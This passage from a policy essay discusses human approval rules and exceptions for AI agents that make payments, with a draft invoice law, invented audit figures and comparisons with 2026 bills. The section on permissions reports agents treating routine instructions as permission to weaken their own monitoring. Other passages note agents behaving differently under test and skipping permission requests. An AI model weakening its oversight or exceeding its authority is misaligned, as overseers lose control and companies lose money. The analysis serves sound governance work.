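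NHTSA has begun rewriting the standards themselves. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). Once the new standards are finished, exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The cap would then no longer matter for these cars. The best argument for a cap may be that it gives companies that want to grow a reason to support a general rule.

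However, the general rule can be weaker than the exemption it replaces. Zoox's exemption requires remote assistants and monthly reports, but a company that doesn't need an exemption doesn't have to meet those conditions. NHTSA is funding a project to help develop performance standards for automated driving. If it takes the full three years planned, it will end about a year after Zoox's exemption expires. A regulator that turns an exemption into a general rule should keep the exemption's conditions unless it has evidence that they are unnecessary.

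A company might also skip the exemption process. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab robotaxi on the road in Austin without seeking an exemption. If Tesla can keep operating the Cybercab without penalty, Zoox's competitors will have less reason to accept conditions like those Zoox agreed to.

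Being the only company with an exemption has advantages too. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the concern that NHTSA will shape its future standards around Zoox's technology, because the agency has said its oversight will evolve as that technology advances. An AI regulator would run the same risk of favoring one vendor if all its evidence about exempt agents came from that vendor.

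### Earned autonomy

Most exceptions considered so far depend on the kind of action, such as a small payment to a familiar account. An exception can also depend on how well a particular agent has performed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, produced by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes this approach. Its companion report on AI agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

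Agents now carry out such long chains of actions that nobody can approve each one, and an attacker could wear a reviewer down with a stream of harmless-looking requests. Bengio and colleagues therefore want people to concentrate on risky, sensitive or irreversible actions, and want developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when it needs less approval. They also cite guidance from Amazon's cloud business under which a system automatically loses some autonomy after a security event.

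Companies that sell agents contributed to the report, and they benefit when customers can use agents with less approval. The proposal is still sensible, because it gives vendors a reason to make their agents safer, which a fixed exception for small payments doesn't. Its main weakness is that a few months later the company may be using a different agent from the one with the good record.

Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They recommend continuous monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, because an agent that remembers past sessions and takes in new information may stop behaving as it did when somebody approved it. But a vendor can also replace the underlying model overnight. The new model may make fewer mistakes on average and still accept a fraudulent invoice that the old one would have rejected.

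Starting a new record for every model would be the safest response, but small companies might never finish one. Suppose an agent has to show, with 95% confidence, that it makes mistakes on fewer than one payment in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 checked payments with no mistakes, and even an agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 payments would fail about a quarter of the time. A company with 10,000 payments a month can check 3,000 in nine days. A company with 300 a month needs ten months, so it will never earn the exception if its vendor changes the model every four months.

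A quicker check is to test the new model on 3,000 old invoices for which the company already knows the right answer. This takes hours and would reveal many new mistakes, but it can't test the model against frauds that nobody has tried yet. The company could then have a person approve a random tenth of the exempt payments for a month before relying fully on the exception again. Vendors could also pool results from several customers with similar invoices.

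A vendor that must repeat the test only after a "major" update will call most updates minor. The law should require the test whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change, since software can log all three. NHTSA's condition that Zoox report major releases is a start but leaves some room to argue about what counts as major.

A good record can also mislead if the agent behaves differently when people are checking. The Singapore Consensus calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. For payment agents, the regulator could require later audits of randomly chosen payments made without human approval, with no signal to the agent.

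### Measures a regulator can track

A regulator can use a few numbers to check whether a list of exceptions is working. The figures below are invented. They assume that companies must renew exceptions every two years and that the incident rates come from audits of 50,000 randomly chosen payments in each group.

| Measure | Year 3 | Year 5 | Action in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt payments as a share of all covered payments | 60 million of 100 million (60%) | 120 million of 150 million (80%) | Find out which exceptions grew |
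| Renewals without new evidence, as a share of all renewals | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1,170 of 1,800 (65%) | Refuse renewals without a new audit |
| Three largest vendors' share of exempt payments, compared with their 45% share of all covered payments | 50% | 72% | Compare their applications with those of rivals |
| Harmful payments sent per 10,000 exempt payments | 6 | 12 | Accept no new claims under the exceptions with rising losses, and lower their ceilings |
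| Harmful payments sent per 10,000 payments that a person approved | 16 | 15 | None |
| Declarations that the law doesn't apply, per exception claimed | 400 for 4,000 (0.1) | 3,000 for 5,000 (0.6) | Inspect a sample and tighten the trigger |

Growth in the number of payments explains only part of the increase in exempt ones. If the exempt share had stayed at 60%, there would be 90 million exempt payments in year 5, so the other 30 million come from wider use of the exceptions. The incident rate has also doubled, so estimated harmful exempt payments have risen from 36,000 to 144,000 a year. If the rate had stayed at 6 per 10,000 or fallen, and companies had supported their renewals with new audits, the regulator could reasonably have let use of the exceptions grow.

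The law exempts the payments that seemed safest to begin with, so the lower losses from exempt payments, which companies will point out, don't show that approval is useless. A fairer test is to send some exempt payments to a reviewer anyway, mixed in with the others, and count how many harmful ones the reviewer stops. At $2 an approval, reviewing 50,000 exempt payments would cost $100,000. At three minutes a payment, the later audit of 50,000 would take 2,500 hours, or less than two officials' time for a year.

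The three largest vendors now handle about 86 million exempt payments a year, and one bad update could affect a large share of those at once. The regulator could require these vendors to release updates to a few customers first. They may have more exempt customers because their agents are better, but their growth could also be a result of the exemption procedure, so the regulator should check whether smaller vendors' customers wait longer for decisions.

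The last measure shows whether companies are avoiding the mandate without claiming a listed exception. For the US government's own AI, the ratio of reclassifications to waivers was extremely high. In the invented example, claims rose by a quarter while declarations that the law doesn't apply rose more than sevenfold. Either the trigger has a gap or claiming an exception has become too slow. A regulator can calculate the ratio of declarations to claims only if companies must file something when they decide that the law doesn't cover them.

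## A worked draft for AI agents that make payments

A short law on invoice agents can combine most of the choices discussed so far. The amounts and periods in this draft are invented, and a legislature would need data on real payments to set them.

1. **Coverage.** This law applies to every payment from a company's account that software starts or recommends.
2. **Approval.** Before the payment leaves, an employee whom the company has named for this purpose must approve it. The employee must see the invoice, the matching order or contract, the payee's account number and the company's other payments to that payee in the last 30 days. No employee may approve more than 120 payments a day.
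3. **Exceptions.** The company does not need approval for:
   - a small payment, meaning $1,000 or less to a known payee, if the company's unapproved small payments to that payee total no more than $3,000 in any 30 days;
   - a fixed-price payment, meaning one to a known payee whose amount and date both appear in a contract that an employee signed;
   - a tax payment to an account on the regulator's published list.

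A payee is known if a named employee approved a payment to the same account at least 30 days earlier. The limits apply to the combined payments of all the company's software. The only other exception is clause 7.
4. **Proof and filing.** The company must file a declaration before it uses an exception, and 30 days before it uses the fixed-price exception. In a dispute, the company must show from records made at the time that the exception more likely than not applied.
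5. **Expiry.** A declaration expires after two years. Before the company can file another, an auditor assigned by the regulator must audit 500 randomly chosen exempt payments, or all of them if there are fewer.
6. **Register.** The regulator publishes each declaration on the register the day it arrives, and later publishes the number of payments the company made under it. A declaration has no effect until it is on the register.
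7. **Emergencies.** If delay would endanger someone's life or health and the company cannot reach a named employee, any other employee may authorise the payment. The company must report the payment the next working day.
8. **Permissions and monitoring.** A named employee must approve any change to the software's permissions, spending limits, records or monitoring, whoever proposes it. No exception applies to these changes, including clause 7.

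### How the clauses work

Clause 1 uses the trigger suggested earlier, which also covers payments that a clerk sends on the software's recommendation. Clause 2 requires the approver to be an employee because some software can approve requests. For example, the system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) pauses an agent before it uses a sensitive tool, but a company can configure the system to approve the use automatically.

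The definition of a known payee is the main protection against fraud. If a supplier appears to change its bank account, the new account counts as unknown until an employee has approved a payment to it and 30 days have passed. If the change was fraudulent, the real supplier will probably have complained by then that its money hasn't arrived.

The fixed-price exception is meant for rent, equipment leases and insurance instalments. A mistake could cost a large sum every month, so the company must give 30 days' notice. The exception for taxes is safer, since a tax office can return an overpayment and a fraudster can't collect the payment.

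Clause 4 requires records made at the time because otherwise a company could look for a suitable exception after something went wrong. The records must also connect each payment to an invoice and an order. Fortune (2026) describes an example of the problem, in which a shopping agent buys a shirt when its user asked it only to find one. The payment records are correct, but they don't show what the user asked for.

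Declarations expire automatically, so delays at the regulator can't prolong them. A new AI model doesn't end a declaration, because these exceptions depend on the payment and not on the agent's past performance.

Fraudsters can use the public register to find companies that pay small invoices without looking at them, so the register should leave out the names of payees.

Suppose a large company's agent makes 10,000 payments a day, all to known payees, and 400 of them are above the $1,000 threshold. At three minutes each, the 400 approvals take 20 hours. If each person can approve at most 120 payments a day, the company needs four people. The fixed-price exception exempts 250 of the 400 payments from approval, and the remaining 150 take 7.5 hours, which two people can manage.

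### Splitting payments

Without the $3,000 total, an employee who wants to avoid approval could split a $9,000 invoice into ten payments of $900. The total stops this only if the company counts properly:

| Limit on unapproved payments | What leaves without approval |
|---|---|
| $1,000 a payment | All ten payments, $9,000 |
| The same, plus $3,000 in 30 days for each of five agents | All ten payments, two from each agent |
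| The same, plus $3,000 in 30 days for all agents together | Three payments, $2,700 |

A company that checks each agent's permissions separately may overlook a gap in the second limit. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, the budget field caps each permission but doesn't track total spending, so another component has to add up the payments. *Concordat* (2026) avoids double use by taking the second agent's allowance out of the first one's when one agent hands work to another.

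Simultaneous payments can also exceed a limit together when each is within it alone. Suppose a payee has already received $2,000 of a $3,000 limit and two payments of $900 arrive at once. If software compares each with the remaining $1,000, both pass and the total reaches $3,800. The payment system in *AESP* (2026) checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single step, so the second payment would fail.

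The total would also send some legitimate payments for approval, because some suppliers regularly send several small invoices a month. If 2% of the company's 9,600 daily small payments exceeded the total, 192 more payments a day would need approval. That would add 9.6 hours of work a day, canceling most of the 12.5 hours saved by the fixed-price exception. A legislature should look at what ordinary suppliers receive before it settles on $3,000. The total would also slow theft without stopping it, since a thief who stayed under it each month could still take about $36,000 a year through one known payee.

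Limiting the number of payments is sometimes better than limiting the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The company has approved a substitute recipient for each payment but expects to use at most one. The company then decides to redirect the payment of 12.

A cap on the total amount going to substitutes must be at least 12, or the agent couldn't make that payment. But a cap of 12 would also allow the other three substitute payments instead. Before the payment system can verify which plan is current, a compromised agent could send 12 to the old recipient and 4 to each of three wrong ones, misdirecting a total of 24. Limiting the agent to one substitute payment would reduce that total to 16.

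The difference was smaller in larger batches with more varied amounts. For 16 to 64 payments, the count limit reduced the worst-case loss by 10% to 17%. On another set of examples, it reduced the loss by less than 3%. The invoice law partly avoids the problem by requiring approval for new accounts, but a supplier's backup account could already be known. A company that keeps many backup accounts might want to limit how often its agent can switch.

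### What software can check

Most of the conditions in clause 3 are simple enough for ordinary software to check before the agent pays. Using software for these checks is much safer than describing the law to the agent and hoping it complies. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes a check with three possible results: allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. The same facts always give the same result, and the check refuses the action if the rules are unavailable.

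*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) sets out machine-readable rules, similar to the invoice law, for an AI agent that makes payments. The agent can't make a high-value payment without a treasury officer's approval. Some approved payments must be reported to the US financial crimes agency, unless the payee is exempt. Software refuses anything the rules don't expressly permit.

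The prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds and records which version of the rules it used, which would help a company prove its case under clause 4. But it only simulates the check that an approval is genuine, and a real system would need to verify the officer's digital signature.

| Condition | Who can check it before payment | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the payment and 30-day total | Software, from a shared ledger | Agents keep separate ledgers |
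| Known payee | Software, from past approvals | An employee once approved a fraudster's account |
| Amount and date in a contract | Software, after an employee has entered the terms | The employee types $14,000 instead of $1,400 |
| Tax office's account | Software, from the regulator's list | The agent pays too much |
| Danger to life or health | A person | An employee treats an ordinary delay as an emergency |
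| No named employee available | Software can log the calls, but a person must judge whether they were enough | The company has named only one employee |

The software must get its facts from somewhere other than the agent. In *TrustBound* (2026), the payment service uses only facts from the authenticated checkout. If someone pairs a signed $200 checkout with a separate claim that the price is $1, the service rejects it. For invoices, the equivalent is to read the amount and account number from the instruction going to the bank.

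Software can't make some judgments, however precisely the drafter writes the exception. It can confirm that a contract sets a payment of $20,000 for 1 March, but not that the builder did the work well. The drafter should therefore leave payments that depend on the quality of the work out of the fixed-price exception. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also cautions that software with a wrong rule or a missing exception will still make wrong decisions. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the rules as code with a set of test payments, so that vendors don't each have to translate the statute.

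A legislature could also delay an exception until software can check it. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, drafted a sample clause under which an AI law takes effect only after an official finds that software can tell which systems the law covers. The software's error rates could not exceed 1%, and each check could cost at most $10,000. LawAI acknowledges that a reluctant official could delay the law by withholding the finding.

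For payments, it would be better to apply the approval requirement at once and delay only the exception. Companies that wanted the exception would then have a reason to press for a decision. But if software wrongly exempted even 1% of the 150 daily payments that still need approval, about three would go through without approval every two days, which isn't negligible.

### Five cases

| Case | Under the draft law | Under "reasonable oversight" |
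|---|---|---|
| A known supplier's $3,800 invoice arrives on Friday evening, with a 2% discount for payment by Sunday | The payment waits for approval, and the company loses $76 if nobody is working | The agent pays, and probably nobody objects |
| An employee splits a $9,000 invoice into ten payments of $900 | Three payments leave, and the fourth needs approval | All ten may leave, though a court could later treat them as one |
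| An email gives a new bank account for the $40,000 monthly rent | The account is unknown, so an employee must approve the payment | The result depends on what checks a court would expect |
| A hospital must pay for insulin at two in the morning, and no named employee answers | A nurse authorises the payment, and the hospital reports it the next working day | The agent pays, and the hospital may learn later whether that was reasonable |
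| An agent opens a free account with a new supplier and orders $30,000 of goods on credit | The agent has made no payment, so nobody has to approve the order | A court could find that a careful company would have restricted the agent's orders |

The draft is probably too strict about the $3,800 invoice. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a company lets its agent pay an invoice for that amount to an established vendor because the agent's limit is $5,000. Under the invented figures used earlier, exempting payments between $1,000 and $5,000 would cost slightly more than it saved. If many suppliers offered discounts like this one, the exemption could save more than it cost.

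In the rent case, the law only ensures that a person sees the email. The fraud still succeeds if the employee approves the payment without calling the landlord on a number the company already had. Clause 2 could sensibly require that call for any new account.

The draft handles the credit purchase badly, because by the time an employee sees the invoice, the company already owes the money and may breach the contract by refusing to pay. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a free account can give an agent new authority, and spending limits do not cover it. Clause 8 might not help, because a company could argue that it covers only permissions in the company's own systems. A court applying "reasonable oversight" would not have this difficulty.

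The drafter could extend clause 8 to any account that lets software commit the company to pay. That would close this gap, but employees would have to read the terms of many harmless free accounts to find out which ones offer credit.

A flexible standard is less useful when the agent has to decide whether to ask. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students read 156 short scenarios, such as an agent deleting a file, and chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only about half of the scenarios. Ten AI models also judged proposed actions, then carried out some of the same tasks. Every model asked the user less often when doing the task than it chose asking when judging the action. One model chose asking in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of its attempts.

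This may exaggerate the problem, because the tasks never mentioned permission and the scenarios were invented. But when Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, the models followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy, and on one set of written policies their only errors were asking unnecessary questions. So even a company that lets its agent help apply the law would do better to list exceptions than to tell the agent to be reasonable.

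### Changes to permissions and monitoring

Companies can weaken oversight gradually without any agent misbehaving. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relax confirmation requirements and raise limits step by step, until a system that began as a cautious pilot can act largely on its own and nobody can say who decided that. Clause 8 requires a named employee to approve each step. The employee can refuse, and an inspector can later find out who approved a step.

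Approving one payment shouldn't change the agent's limits. In the *Provable Authority* example, two people approve a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, and the $5,000 limit still applies to the agent's next proposal.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. Exceptions for agents must therefore be explicit. If an employee tells an agent to "clear the backlog by tonight", the agent must not be able to treat that as approval for the payments, let alone as permission to switch off the check that is slowing it down. The check also needs to run where the agent can't alter it, because clause 8 alone won't stop an agent that misreads its instructions.

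### Comparable clauses in bills of 2026

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) has several similar clauses but doesn't appear to require approval of payments. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in July, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It covers agents that act for users on large online platforms, so it wouldn't cover most invoice agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) doesn't include an approval requirement among the bill's main parts, which it lists as a right to delegate tasks to an agent, access to platforms for those agents, duties that users can't waive, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission.

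The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Warner's office published in June, doesn't include one in its duties either. It requires an agent to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and follow the user's directions and "reasonable expectations", which is a flexible standard. But it prohibits the agent from passing authority to another company's agent unless the user has given express, specific and revocable authorisation, in which case the second agent has the same duties. That clause is close to a strict default with one listed exception.

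The June draft also requires real-time records of what an agent does, but lets the user order the agent to delete them. This right protects a consumer's privacy, although in an invoice law it would let a company destroy the evidence that an exception didn't apply. Certification by a recognised body can also shift the burden of proof the other way, because it creates a presumption that an agent complies with its duties.

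Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The model provision has the same gap. It determines whether the company broke the law, but not whether the company, the vendor or the supplier pays. According to Representative Foster's office, a witness for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told Congress that questions about unauthorised payments by agents are "just beginning to be investigated and considered".

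Banks lack detailed federal guidance on AI agents. Joshi and colleagues report that the model risk guidance three US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes agentic AI but leaves each bank responsible for governing it.
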